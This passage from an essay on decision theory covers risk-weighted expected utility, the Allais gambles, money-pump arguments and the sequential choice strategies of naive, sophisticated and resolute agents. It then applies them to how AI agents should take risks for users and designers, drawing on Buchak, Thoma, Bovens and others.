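| Offer of a sure 0.995 instead | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Choice on the 11% branch | Gambles | Would gamble | Takes the million |
| Free information before choosing | Sees no harm in it | Refuses | Not harmed by it |

The naive agent turns down an option worth 0.995 and then ends up with a gamble it had valued at 0.9901. A bookie can also charge it for changing its mind. Suppose a bonus raises Gamble 2's payoff on the 89% branch from 1 to 1.001 units of utility. Before the draw, Gamble 2 is still worth only about 0.991, so the naive agent chooses the million. After the draw, the agent prefers Gamble 2 whichever branch it is on, so it will pay a fee of 0.0005 to switch. It ends up with Gamble 2 minus the fee, when it could have chosen Gamble 2 at the start without paying the fee.

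This bookie gets nothing from a sophisticated agent, which instead pays to avoid the information. Briggs explains that the two schemes rely on incompatible assumptions about how the agent chooses. Neither scheme works on a resolute agent.

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarizes a result that Peter Hammond published in 1988. If an agent always follows its plans, and its choice at each point depends only on what can still happen, its preferences must satisfy independence. The resolute agent meets the first condition but gives up the second. On the 11% branch, it turns down a gamble it would otherwise value at 1.65 because 89 other tickets could have been drawn earlier.

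### Whether the losses show irrationality

Buchak rejects naive choice but thinks cautious agents can defend either of the other two approaches. She argues that the sophisticated agent does as well as it can, because the better plan was never available to it. The agent cannot make its later self take the million before the draw, and once the draw has happened it is too late to change what its earlier self gave up.

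The philosopher Arif Ahmed, in a 2016 review of Buchak's book, replies that predicting a choice doesn't remove the alternative. An agent that will gamble because it will want to is still able to take the million. He compares the agent to Charlie, who would like one glass of wine but knows that after one he will want a second. Charlie would rather have none than two, so he drinks nothing. His choice is sensible, but he has reason to regret the change in preference that makes it necessary. Ahmed thinks an agent with a convex risk function has the same reason for regret. Gustafsson makes a similar point about people whose preferences go round in a circle. The money-pump argument is against their preferences, not their first choice, which may be the best response to those preferences.

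This reply seems right, at least for artificial agents. A person may be unable to bind her later self, but a designer can decide whether an agent keeps to its plans. If the designer could have built a resolute agent but built a sophisticated one instead, saying that the better plan was unavailable is a weak defense.

Buchak has a different and stronger defense of refusing information, which is that true information can mislead. Suppose the agent holds the ticket that pays nothing under Gamble 2. When it learns that its ticket is among the 11, its probability of winning five million rises from 10% to about 91%, so it gambles and loses. Before the draw, a cautious agent may reasonably decide that the risk of being misled in this way outweighs the benefit of the information. After the draw it judges from a different position, and Buchak holds that neither position is better.

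Ahmed finds this very strange. If Gamble 2 carries the small bonus, the agent knows in advance that it will be glad to have the information whatever the answer is, yet it pays to avoid hearing the answer. He doesn't see how learning the answer to a question could, by itself, change whether the answer was worth having.

The disagreement is about dominance. Buchak accepts statewise dominance but rejects a stronger rule, event-wise dominance. Under that rule, if an agent would prefer one option whichever of several events it learned had happened, it should already prefer that option. She objects that an event can contain states with different results. For example, the gamble is better given that the ticket is one of the 11, but worse on the single ticket that pays nothing.

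Ahmed tries to show that the stronger rule is obvious. If you prefer lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y, you should also prefer a coin flip between X and some third thing, Z, to a coin flip between Y and Z. REU doesn't guarantee this. Kate, for example, prefers her reservation at Restaurant B to trying A, but reverses her preference when there is an even chance that a friend will take her to A anyway. The reversal looks absurd with unlabeled lottery tickets, but Kate's is intelligible because the friend's offer halves the chance that trying A will leave her without dinner. Intuitions about the rule seem to depend on the example, so the rule is weak ground for calling every cautious agent irrational.

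Briggs's review argues that if sophisticated choice is the right model, REU may be too permissive, because it allows sequences of choices that leave the agent worse off in every state. Another drawback is practical: the parts of a decision no longer have fixed values, so an agent can't calculate them once and reuse them. Briggs suggests, though Buchak doesn't share this view, that REU might supplement expected utility theory instead of replacing it, with different standards of rationality for different purposes.

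### What counts as a money pump

The LessWrong essay argues that independence is not necessary for avoiding exploitation, and that people should give up expected utility theory. It originally said that sophisticated and resolute agents were both immune to money pumps, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed this in a comment. On Gustafsson's definition, the usual one, an agent is money-pumped if it knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. A sophisticated agent sometimes does this, as when it accepts 0.995 in place of the tree.

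The essay used a narrower definition, under which an agent is exploitable only if it loses through a series of trades that it accepts one at a time. In a later note, the author conceded the point and described sophisticated choice as exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not. The definition also matters for security, because a developer who tested only for losing sequences of trades would pass a sophisticated agent that pays to avoid information.

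Thornley also raised Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice. When the agent reaches the branch, it may act against its present preferences, which seems irrational. Or it may have changed its preferences to match the plan, in which case nobody has defended the original ones. The author replied that an agent can have preferences about whole plans, and that these need never change. This position is consistent, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that only the remaining possibilities matter to a choice, because it denies that claim.

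The essay connects resolute choice with updateless decision theory, which some AI alignment researchers have developed. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best before it observed anything. The essay quotes one of these researchers, Scott Garrabrant, as saying that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that agents stop caring about possibilities once they observe that they didn't happen. If he is right, the money-pump argument can't settle the matter for an agent whose designers reject that assumption.

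### Bets that arrive separately

An agent can also lose by evaluating related offers one at a time. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce. Jacob values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². A bet that pays $1 with probability 0.3 is worth 0.3² = 0.09 to him on its own, so he will pay at most 9 cents for it. If he sells the bet, he owes $1 if it pays out and keeps his dollar with probability 0.7, so he wants at least 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, or 51 cents. One bookie offers to sell him the bet for 10 cents and a second offers to buy it for 50. Jacob refuses both offers because he judges each by itself, and so misses a guaranteed profit of 40 cents.

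Risk-seeking agents have the opposite problem. With r(p) = √p, an agent will pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 on heads, and the same for a bet that pays $1 on tails. If it buys both at that price, it spends $1.40 to get back $1.

Buchak answers that REU never recommends evaluating the bets separately. If Jacob expects both offers, he should compare complete plans, and the best plan is to buy from one bookie and sell to the other. If he doesn't know about the second bookie, he may well miss the profit, but he never knowingly turns it down. Joyce had supposed that Jacob would have to refuse the first offer and then lower his selling price for the second. Buchak agrees that this would be unreasonable, since refusing a bet doesn't change what he owns.

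Her answer works, but it requires the agent to plan ahead. An expected utility maximizer that values each dollar equally would price the bet at 30 cents for both purposes and accept both offers without looking ahead. A cautious REU agent can earn the same 40 cents only if it considers the offers together.

### Redescribing the outcomes

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can if outcomes are described in more detail. If he is right, a cautious agent maximizes expected utility over the more detailed outcomes.

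Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, explains his method. An outcome becomes a pair, consisting of a result and the gamble that produced it. Its new utility is its old utility multiplied by its REU weight and divided by its probability. For Gamble 2, with r(p) = p², this gives:

| Result | Old utility | Probability | REU weight | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1% | 1.99% | 0 |
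| $1 million | 1 | 89% | 97.01% | 1.09 |
| $5 million | 2 | 10% | 1% | 0.2 |

The expected value of the new utilities is 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.9901, which is the old REU. Buchak had thought no method of this kind would work, because two outcomes with the same utility could receive different new utilities depending on which was ranked first. Pettigrew solves this by treating all outcomes with the same utility as a group, and Buchak accepts that this works.

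Her remaining complaint is that the new utilities don't measure anything recognizable. Here, five million dollars has a lower new utility than one million. Worse, the order depends on where the scale starts, which is supposed to be arbitrary. If the old utilities are −2, −1 and 0 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the new ones are −3.98, −1.09 and 0, and five million again has the highest utility.

This causes a further difficulty in the two-stage tree if the agent keeps its new utilities after it reaches the 11% branch. On the original scale, the gamble has an expected value of 10/11 × 0.2, or about 0.18, compared with 1 for the million, so the agent keeps to its plan. On the shifted scale, the gamble has an expected value of 1/11 × −3.98, or about −0.36, compared with −1 for the million, so the agent abandons its plan. Yet both scales represent the same preferences before the draw. So although Pettigrew's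 method can reproduce the agent's choices between complete gambles, it does not determine what the agent should do partway through one.

A further question is which redescriptions are legitimate. Gustafsson, who shares Thoma's worry about dividing outcomes without limit, would treat two outcomes as different only if a rational person could prefer one to the other. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that the natural way to describe an outcome is by its material goods, and that anyone who includes more is "redescribing" it. Both points seem sound, so Pettigrew needs to explain why a rational person would care, for its own sake, which gamble her million dollars came from.

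Pettigrew has a separate argument, also made in his 2014 blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, that if an agent departs from expected utility, its preferences don't match its best estimates of what its options are worth. Buchak illustrates the argument with two bets on a fair coin, one paying 100 on heads and the other paying 100 on tails. Each bet is worth 50 by expected utility and 25 by REU with r(p) = p². However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays 0. The squared errors total 5,000 for the expected utility estimates and 6,250 for the REU estimates, so the REU estimates are less accurate either way.

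Buchak stresses that an agent with less accurate estimates in this sense doesn't have to choose a dominated option. The argument shows that REU is a poor forecast of a gamble's payoff, but a cautious agent can accept this if it uses REU only to choose. An assistant should report the ordinary probabilities and averages to its user, even when it doesn't rank the options by those averages.

### How much of a life to include

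The two-stage tree treats the million as a final outcome, the simplification that Thoma and Weisberg object to. In expected utility theory, a planner can replace whatever might still happen after the win with its average utility and get the same answer. Under REU, this replacement can change the answer. With r(p) = p², a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 has an REU of 5/9. The two lower outcomes, taken together as an even chance of 0 or 1, have an REU of 1/4, but replacing both with 1/4 lowers the value of the whole gamble to 4/9.

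This is why Buchak's theory needs fully described outcomes. To test the Allais gambles with such outcomes, Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centered on the prize's utility and with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p² and Buchak's utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the "sure" million has a risk-weighted expected utility of 0.887, and Gamble 2 has 0.900. The agent therefore prefers Gamble 2, as an expected utility maximizer would. It would also choose the gamble if it reached the 11% branch, so it would no longer lose anything in the two-stage tree.

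Thoma and Weisberg tried exponents from 1 to 10 and found no power function that gives the Allais choices with this much background risk. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to nearly 2.9 do give those choices, but a person would then have to be almost perfectly certain that life with the million will turn out better than the life she expected without it.

Buchak has two answers. The first is that bell curves are the wrong shape, because a million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely without limiting the good ones. If the curves are skewed accordingly, and five million is only 1.3 times as valuable as one million, r(p) = p² gives the Allais choices with a spread of up to 0.17. The second is that people who consider the Allais gambles treat the prizes as final, as they are usually meant to in thought experiments. The example then shows that a certain kind of reasoning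 is coherent, even if few real choices are so simple.

*No escape from Allais* (Thoma and Weisberg 2019) raises technical and philosophical problems with both answers. The second answer seems enough to defend the reasoning behind the Allais choices, but it is less helpful to someone building an assistant, because real users have lives outside the gamble. Thoma and Weisberg also cite Buchak's observation that, on plausible assumptions, REU and expected utility recommend nearly the same choices when an agent considers a whole life. They conclude that a planner who has to simplify should use expected utility. An assistant that applies a cautious risk function to each task separately may be much more cautious than the theory recommends.

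### What this means for agents that act in many steps

These arguments show that a designer who gives an agent a cautious risk function also has to decide how the agent plans. None of them requires the designer to use r(p) = p.

An agent that recalculates REU from its current position at every step is naive. It will abandon plans for no reason its user would recognize, and accept a loss to do so. A sophisticated agent is more predictable, but it may decline to look something up before acting because it knows how it would respond to the answer. In the two-stage tree, it would give up at most about 1% of the value of a million dollars. Users may object more to the behavior than to the loss, since they usually expect an assistant to check things when checking is free.

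Resolute choice avoids both problems and is probably the best option for a cautious agent. Software can store a plan more reliably than a person can keep a resolution. The agent must also remember the possibilities that didn't happen, because they are part of the reason for its plan. Oddly, an agent that began before the draw will take the million on the 11% branch, while an identical agent that a user starts on that branch will gamble. Designers would need to decide what counts as the start of a plan, and whether a new instruction from the user begins another.

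Jacob's case shows a danger in dividing work among sub-agents. If a developer gives each bookie's offer to a separate sub-agent with the same cautious risk function, both will refuse, and the user will miss a guaranteed gain of 40 cents. The sub-agents need a shared view of the user's position, or a coordinator that evaluates their proposals together. Thoma and Weisberg's objection also raises the question of how much of the user's life that shared view should include.

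A designer could avoid these difficulties by using expected utility with a curved utility function instead. That may be all the agent needs if the user would not make the Allais choices, but if she would, the agent will sometimes choose a gamble she would have refused.

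## Deciding whether the AI acts for its user or for its designer

A company that sells an AI agent decides in advance how the agent will choose for all its users. Each user faces only a few of those choices, but the company settles thousands at once, and caution that seems sensible in a single case can be a bad policy for thousands. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whose point of view should guide the design and calls this the moral proxy problem.

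Thoma's examples are self-driving cars, trading agents, nursebots and robot teachers. These machines make decisions without continuous human input, but they can't bear moral responsibility, so she treats them as deciding on behalf of humans. She uses "low-level agents" for individual users and anyone else whose decisions the machine takes over, such as drivers, and "high-level agents" for the designers, distributors and regulators who can control the behavior of many machines at once.

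### The standard design is risk neutral

Designers usually begin with an objective function, which scores each outcome by how well it achieves the agent's goals. For a self-driving car, the score might combine speed, fuel use and safety, with weights that determine how much of one is worth giving up for another. The designers then program or train the car to maximize the expected score. Thoma points out that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define a rational agent this way in their AI textbook.

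A car built like this is risk neutral about its objective. In Buchak's terms, its designers have chosen r(p) = p, which rules out pure risk aversion. The designers aim for this, but only testing can show whether a trained model behaves this way.

### Two cases in which people might be cautious

Thoma's first case is an automated rescue center that can send a team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. All lives count equally. The expected number saved at Accident 2 is 1.5, so a risk-neutral center would send the team there. Thoma thinks that many people would choose Accident 1 even after reflection, and that choosing it would be neither irrational nor immoral. For anyone unconvinced, she lowers the chance of success at Accident 2 to 34%. The expected number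 saved there is then 1.02, so a risk-neutral center would still choose Accident 2 over saving one person for certain.

REU can represent this caution. In the 50% version, with r(p) = p², going to Accident 2 is worth 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, compared with 1 for Accident 1. Any risk function with r(0.5) below 1/3 favors the certain rescue.

In the second case, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the side of the road while another car with two passengers comes up from behind in the next lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both passengers. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma expects many people would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people.

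This case is harder to explain with REU. With r(p) = p², staying is worth −1 + 0.997² = −0.0060 and changing is worth −2 + 2 × 0.999² = −0.0040, so even this fairly cautious agent changes lanes. If r(p) is a power of p, the agent stays only if the exponent is above about 480. An agent that cautious would judge the options in most everyday choices by their worst possible outcomes.

In a seminar talk, *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, Thoma says that nobody has to be that extreme to stay in the lane, because giving extra weight to the worst outcomes may be enough. She is right, but the extra weight has to fall on very small chances of disaster. For example, the function r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) gives a 0.1% chance of the worst outcome a weight of 3.2%, and a 0.3% chance a weight of 5.5%. Two deaths weighted at 3.2% are worse than one weighted at 5.5%, so the car stays in the lane. The same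 function also favors Accident 1, so a single risk attitude can fit both of Thoma's cases.

Thoma relies on intuition for both cases, and intuitions about saving lives are unstable. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao discusses a similar choice between saving 400 people for certain and a 50% chance of saving 1,000. He concedes that the wording effects Tversky and Kahneman found in their epidemic problem would weaken such judgments as evidence. These judgments still show that maximizing expected value often conflicts with what people think is right.

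### What repetition does

Now suppose a designer must choose one rule for 100 independent rescues. Always choosing Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people, while always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average. The second rule saves fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer attempts succeed, which has a probability of 0.04%, or about 1 in 2,300. Thoma says the probability is below 0.5%, which is true but understates her case.

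For the car, she imagines 100,000 independent encounters. Staying in the lane every time kills 300 people on average, with a 0.14% chance of fewer than 250 deaths. (Thoma puts this chance below 0.1%, which is slightly too low.) Changing lanes every time kills 200 on average, with a 0.7% chance of more than 250 deaths. The chance that always changing lanes kills more people than always staying is roughly 1 in 10,000.

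Thoma concludes that anyone who controls this many decisions would be unreasonably cautious to insist on the safer option. REU implies the same conclusion without any change in the risk function, which is r(p) = p² throughout the table.

| Number of rescues | Saved by always choosing Accident 1 | Average saved by always choosing Accident 2 | REU of always choosing Accident 2 | Chance that Accident 2 saves fewer |
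|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.09 | 12.5% |
| 30 | 30 | 45 | 40.4 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 141.5 | 0.04% |

As in the treatment case, the deduction for caution is half the average gap between two independent draws. For one rescue, the average gap is 1.5 lives, so the deduction is half of the expected benefit. For 100 rescues, the average gap between two totals is about 17 lives, so the deduction is about 8.5 from an expected 150 lives saved. The expected benefit grows in proportion to the number of rescues, while the gap grows with the square root of that number. Three rescues are enough to make the riskier rule better.

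The risk function r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) favors staying in the lane in a single encounter but changing lanes over 100,000 encounters. Over that many encounters, it treats changing lanes as equivalent to about 214 certain deaths and staying as equivalent to about 312.

Some agents never switch, such as a maximin chooser, who always goes to Accident 1 because all 100 attempts at Accident 2 could fail. Zhao also warns that telling a cautious person that a bad total is very unlikely may beg the question, since she is cautious because she gives extra weight to unlikely bad outcomes. The REU calculation avoids this objection because it includes the extra weight. The most extreme agents still won't accept the rule with the higher expected value, but Zhao claims only that everyone else should prefer it.

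### Samuelson's colleague

Economists have argued about this pattern since 1963, when Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The rescue choice has the same structure, because going to Accident 2 either loses one life or gains two compared with saving one person for certain.

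The REU figures therefore carry over. As Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, calculates, one bet is worth −$25 to someone who values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p², and he would accept any series of three or more. A series of 100 is worth about $4,155 to him. (Thoma gives $4,004.56, which is a little too low.)

Samuelson thought his colleague was being irrational. If the colleague dislikes the bet whatever his wealth, then after 99 bets he should refuse the hundredth. The 99th bet is then the last, so he should refuse that too, and so on back to the first. According to *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* in The Economist, Samuelson also denied that repetition makes betting safer, because the possible loss rises with the number of bets, reaching $10,000 after 100.

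Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximizer cannot accept the series if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might take him to. If he would take the single bet once he was richer, he can sometimes accept the series. *The rationality of accepting compounds of unattractive gambles* (Chew and Epstein, 1987) shows that more general theories of preference allow the colleague to accept the series even if he would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth.

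Samuelson's backward reasoning is still a problem for an REU agent that receives the bets one at a time. If it is sophisticated, it predicts that it will refuse the last bet, and ends up refusing them all. It would pay up to $4,155 to commit itself to accepting them. A designer avoids this problem because she writes one rule that covers every case, and the agent cannot reconsider later. Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, suggests a similar remedy for governments, which can pass laws that remove tempting options from their own future choices. Many have made it illegal for lawmakers to interfere with their central bank's interest rates.

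### Users have a long run too

Thoma observes that individual users, like designers, face many similar gambles over time, because people choose how to get to work and where to have lunch almost every day. A resolute agent that considers all these gambles in advance would be close to risk neutral about each one. So an assistant that books a user's taxis or compares prices for her should probably be nearly risk neutral, even if she is cautious and it serves only her.

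Zhao extends the argument to decisions that never recur. He argues that each choice a person makes should follow the policy she would prefer for the whole series of different choices she makes in a lifetime, or that many people make together. If this works, a reflective user and the designer want the same thing, and the moral proxy problem mostly disappears. But a cautious person may deny that her preference about the series should decide the single choice. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, argues that long-run arguments don't refute the theories that permit risk aversion.

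Thoma's position in 2022 is narrower. She accepts that users should be neutral about risks they face very often, but thinks the conflict remains for choices that are rare and serious for each individual. For example, few human rescue coordinators face a situation like her first case more than once, but the designer of an automated center has to plan for all such situations.

### When repetition does not justify neutrality

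The argument needs many cases when the riskier option is only slightly better on average. In the version of the rescue case with a 34% chance of success, choosing Accident 2 100 times saves 102 people on average, but there is about a 46% chance that it saves fewer than 100. With r(p) = p², the agent values those 100 choices at only about 94 certain rescues, so it still prefers the 100 certain rescues. The preference reverses only at roughly 1,600 rescues, and reducing the chance of doing worse to 0.5% takes more than 30,000. Neutrality is therefore hardest to justify for a designer with only a few hundred cases in the same version where caution is most attractive in a single case.

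A more serious problem is that the cases may not be independent, since copies of one program may share a mistaken assumption. Suppose that each attempt at Accident 2 still has a 50% chance of success, but a single hidden fact about the software determines whether all 100 succeed or all fail. The designer then faces an even chance of saving 300 people or nobody. With r(p) = p², this gamble is worth 75, compared with 100 for the certain rescues. It is the single gamble multiplied by 100, so any reason for caution in one case applies to all of them. Stefánsson makes the same point with three copies of a bet that loses 1 or gains 2. They are worth about +0.09 if independent and −0.75 if perfectly correlated.

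If the cars' risks were perfectly correlated, the choice would be between a 0.1% chance of 200,000 deaths from changing lanes and a 0.3% chance of 100,000 deaths otherwise. Changing lanes would still have the lower expected number of deaths, but a regulator who chose it could no longer say it was almost certain to save lives.

Real systems probably lie between these extremes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one shared cause decides all 100 rescues, and otherwise they are independent. The chance that always choosing Accident 2 saves fewer people then rises from 0.04% to about 5%. With r(p) = p², the riskier rule is still worth about 129, well above the safer rule's 100. The preference reverses only when the chance of a shared cause reaches about 39%. A moderately cautious designer can therefore tolerate some correlation, but she needs evidence that it is limited.

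Correlation can even help if the designer can learn from the early cases. Stefánsson notes that a planner may accept a risky social experiment because she can stop it if it does harm and keep the benefits if it works. If a shared fact determines the outcome of all 100 rescues and they happen one after another, the center can try Accident 2 once. If that fails, it returns to certain rescues and saves 99 people in total, and if it succeeds, it continues and saves 300. With r(p) = p², this plan is worth about 149, more than the 141.5 for independent rescues. The plan works only if the first result reliably predicts the rest and arrives before the center must make the other choices. A company that updates every copy of its software on the same day loses much of this advantage.

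### The case for the user

Thoma's main argument for the user's point of view appeals to liberal neutrality, the idea that powerful institutions shouldn't impose one answer on questions about which reasonable people disagree. If several risk attitudes are reasonable, a technology company has no obvious authority to choose among them. One solution is to let people make some decisions themselves. For example, some philosophers and lawyers have proposed adjustable ethics settings for self-driving cars that would let owners decide how the car trades off one person's safety against another's. Thoma notes that these proposals usually leave out risk attitudes, and argues that their supporters should add a risk setting.

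She is less persuaded by the objection that fixed settings are paternalistic. A rule is paternalistic only if the decision was the user's to make, which is the point in dispute.

Fairness in assigning responsibility is another reason for the AI to act for its user. If an owner must answer for what her machine does, it seems unfair to judge her by a choice that makes sense only as part of a policy for thousands of machines. When a neutral rescue center chooses Accident 2 and saves nobody, the local service that runs it has to explain why it didn't save the person it could certainly have saved. Users are also closer to the harm, since they decide to switch the machine on and may have to live with the memory of what it did.

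### The case for the designer

The designer can reply that she does control all these cases. In *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf*, Thoma (2021) points out that in many areas nobody had this control before. Laws and guidelines had only a limited effect on what a driver did in the last second before a crash. Now the designer writes the rule beforehand, with time to think. To build cautious cars, she would have to ignore the roughly 100 extra deaths she expects in 100,000 encounters.

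Luck is another reason to place responsibility above the individual owner. Two owners may use identical cars in identical ways, yet only one encounters a stumbling pedestrian. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that it would be unfair to blame only the unlucky owner, and propose that all users of that type of car share responsibility. Thoma adds that holding the manufacturer responsible would also avoid this unfairness, and that it would then be natural to design the car from the manufacturer's point of view.

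Designers can also coordinate machines that affect one another. Cars with a common driving style may prevent traffic jams, and a shared rule can stop owners from all choosing selfish settings that leave everyone worse off. Users could agree to such rules for their own benefit. But Thoma built her two cases to exclude this benefit. The outcomes are independent, so a risk-neutral rule doesn't improve any cautious user's odds, and cautious users have no reason of their own to accept it.

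### Who bears the risk

The strength of these arguments depends on who gains and loses. In both of Thoma's cases the machine imposes risks on strangers, which weakens the user's claim. It is hard to see why a pedestrian's chance of survival should depend on how cautious the owner of a passing car is. The strangers also have a reason to prefer risk neutrality even if the choice is never repeated. Someone who knows only that she is one of the four accident victims has a 25% chance of survival if the team goes to Accident 1 and a 37.5% chance if it goes to Accident 2, so she should want it to go to Accident 2 however cautious she is.

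The situation is different when the user bears the risk herself. Suppose an assistant offers Samuelson's bet to 100 people, each of whom would refuse it. A designer who accepts for all of them will almost certainly increase their total wealth, by $5,000 on average. But each user gets only her own result, so she still faces the gamble she didn't want, with a 50% chance of losing $100. If the users agreed to pool their results, each would receive about $50 with little risk, and even cautious people might accept. Without pooling, the gain in total wealth is a weak reason to override their refusals.

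Stefánsson's example of a physician shows the same difficulty. A treatment has an even chance of lowering a patient's wellbeing by one unit or raising it by two. He thinks a moderately cautious physician might reasonably withhold it from a single patient but should give it to 100, since their total wellbeing is then almost certain to rise. Yet each of the 100 faces the same odds as the single patient, so if they are as cautious as the physician, they could all refuse.

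### Why shared responsibility does not settle it

Thoma thinks the choice of design isn't helped by the common view that designers, users and others share responsibility for what an AI does. The user faces a decision about a single rescue and the designer faces one about 100, and someone has to decide which problem to solve before anyone can negotiate a solution. Sharing the blame can also be unfair, because designers would answer for an avoidably bad total that resulted from users' caution, and users would answer for individual failures that only the total could justify.

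The claim about negotiation seems too strong, because a user and a designer could each rank the available settings from their own point of view and then bargain, without agreeing on how to describe the problem. But Thoma is right that calling both of them responsible doesn't determine where the center should send its team. A compromise still requires a reason for giving one side more weight.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI agent, which would divide control between user and designer differently. One is a proxy for a particular user, and the other is closer to an off-the-shelf tool that comes with its own risk settings. The distinction is useful, but many products will mix the two. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, divides control in layers. Anthropic calls itself ultimately responsible for the models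 and sets the outer limits, businesses customize the models within those limits, and users can adjust them further where the businesses allow it. Anthropic also wants Claude to be careful about nudging people toward its own opinions, because it talks to so many people at once.

A company could treat risk in the same way, with wide limits for choices that affect only the user and narrow ones for choices that endanger other people. Thoma thinks the right answer may vary with context. Whoever sets the limits must still decide how much avoidable harm to accept in return for users' freedom. If a regulator lets car owners choose and a tenth of the cars stay in their lane, 100,000 encounters like Thoma's will kill about ten more people on average than they would under a fixed neutral setting.

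## Deciding whether to defer to a known risk attitude

Suppose an AI assistant makes a choice for one person that affects nobody else, and it knows what she values and how cautious she is. This leaves open whether the assistant should be as cautious as she is.

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* distinguishes three views about which risk attitude someone should use when choosing for another person. On the deferential view, she must use that person's attitude. On the permissive view, she may use any reasonable attitude, including her own. On the required view, she must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, regardless of her own or the other person's.

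The views give different answers in the treatment case, where the patient can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18. Suppose the patient has the risk function r(p) = p² and would take the safer treatment, but her sister, who is risk neutral, has to choose for her. The deferential view requires the sister to choose the safer treatment, and the permissive view allows either. If the required attitude is risk neutrality, she must choose the riskier treatment, and would have to even if she were as cautious as the patient.

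We can't settle by intuition whether to defer to a person's known risk attitude. Thoma reports that Buchak finds it intuitive that we must, while the philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves.

### Deference and common standards

One argument for deference, which Buchak has made, is that a person's risk attitude helps determine which gambles are in her interest. If this is right, the safer treatment is better for the cautious patient, though it may not be better for a risk-neutral patient with the same values. A sister who wants to do what is best for the patient then has to take the patient's caution into account.

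Another argument appeals to autonomy. Thoma attributes it to the philosopher Jonker, and interprets Hecht's complaint that non-deference is paternalistic in the same way. The patient would have chosen the safer treatment herself, and respecting her means choosing as she would have, at least if that doesn't clearly go against her interests. This argument is stronger when the decision would normally be hers. A relative who stands in for an unconscious patient may have instructions, and takes on an obligation to follow them by accepting the role. A health official deciding which treatments to fund isn't standing in for anyone in this sense, because that decision was never the patients' to make.

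Those who defend a required risk attitude mostly have in mind cases where nobody knows how cautious the person is. But people also apply common standards where they could find out. Health economists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. They usually value each state of health by asking questions that involve no risk, then compare treatments by their expected QALYs. Thoma points out that this kind of analysis applies risk neutrality to every patient, however cautious. One advantage is that two people with the same illness and the same values get the same recommendation. A cautious patient could reply that the recommendation ignores one way her interests differ from other people's. So the standard is hard to defend for a single patient unless the argument about interests is wrong.

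Buchak argues that concern for whichever of a person's possible future selves turns out worst off is a moral reason to require caution. She uses this argument only where the person's risk attitude is unknown, and Thoma thinks that restriction needs more justification. A bold patient's unlucky future self is just as badly off as anyone else's, so the argument, if it works at all, seems to support overriding the bold patient too. Buchak doesn't accept that conclusion.

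### The chooser's own caution

Bovens (2014), in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, defends the permissive view by considering how people feel when a gamble fails. Someone who gambles with her own welfare and loses can accept the result as her own doing, but good people find it much harder to accept losing a gamble with someone else's welfare. A decision-maker may therefore refuse a risk that the other person would reasonably take, because she can't accept being responsible for such a bad outcome. Bovens considers this extra caution permissible but not obligatory.

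*The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others* gives the example of an obstetrician managing a difficult labor. She can continue with a vaginal birth, which has a 2/3 chance of the best outcome (utility 1) and a 1/3 chance of the worst (utility 0). Or she can perform a C-section, which is safer but takes longer to recover from, and has a guaranteed utility of slightly less than 2/3. A fully informed mother would slightly prefer the vaginal birth.

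Bovens represents the obstetrician's extra caution with a formula that lowers the value of a prospect when its outcomes are more spread out. At the intermediate setting he uses for illustration, the value of the vaginal birth falls from 2/3 to 4/9, the same value that r(p) = p² gives. The obstetrician would then perform any C-section with a utility above 0.44, while the mother would want one only if its utility were above 0.67.

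Bovens thinks this may help explain Johnson and Rehavi's finding that mothers who are doctors are less likely to have unscheduled C-sections than other mothers. He suggests that an obstetrician sees herself as carrying out the mother's decision when the mother is a doctor, but makes the decision herself for other patients. The finding is weak evidence for this explanation, because the difference disappears in hospitals that pay obstetricians a fixed salary. Bovens concedes that this favors another explanation, that some obstetricians operate because it pays better.

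The moral argument doesn't depend on the hospital data, but Thoma finds two difficulties in it. If the obstetrician's distress matters in itself, it is a burden on her, and an obstetrician who counts it is no longer choosing purely on the mother's behalf. So the distress must instead show that the choice of risk attitude is up to whoever makes the decision. But then it is unclear why the obstetrician may be more cautious than the mother and not bolder. A decision-maker could just as well say that she can't let someone miss their only chance of a decent life on her watch.

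The argument is weaker still for an AI, because several people may share responsibility for what it does and it isn't clear who is chiefly responsible. A developer might make every agent cautious because losses would damage the developer's reputation or lead to lawsuits. That motive is understandable, but it concerns the developer's interests, not the user's.

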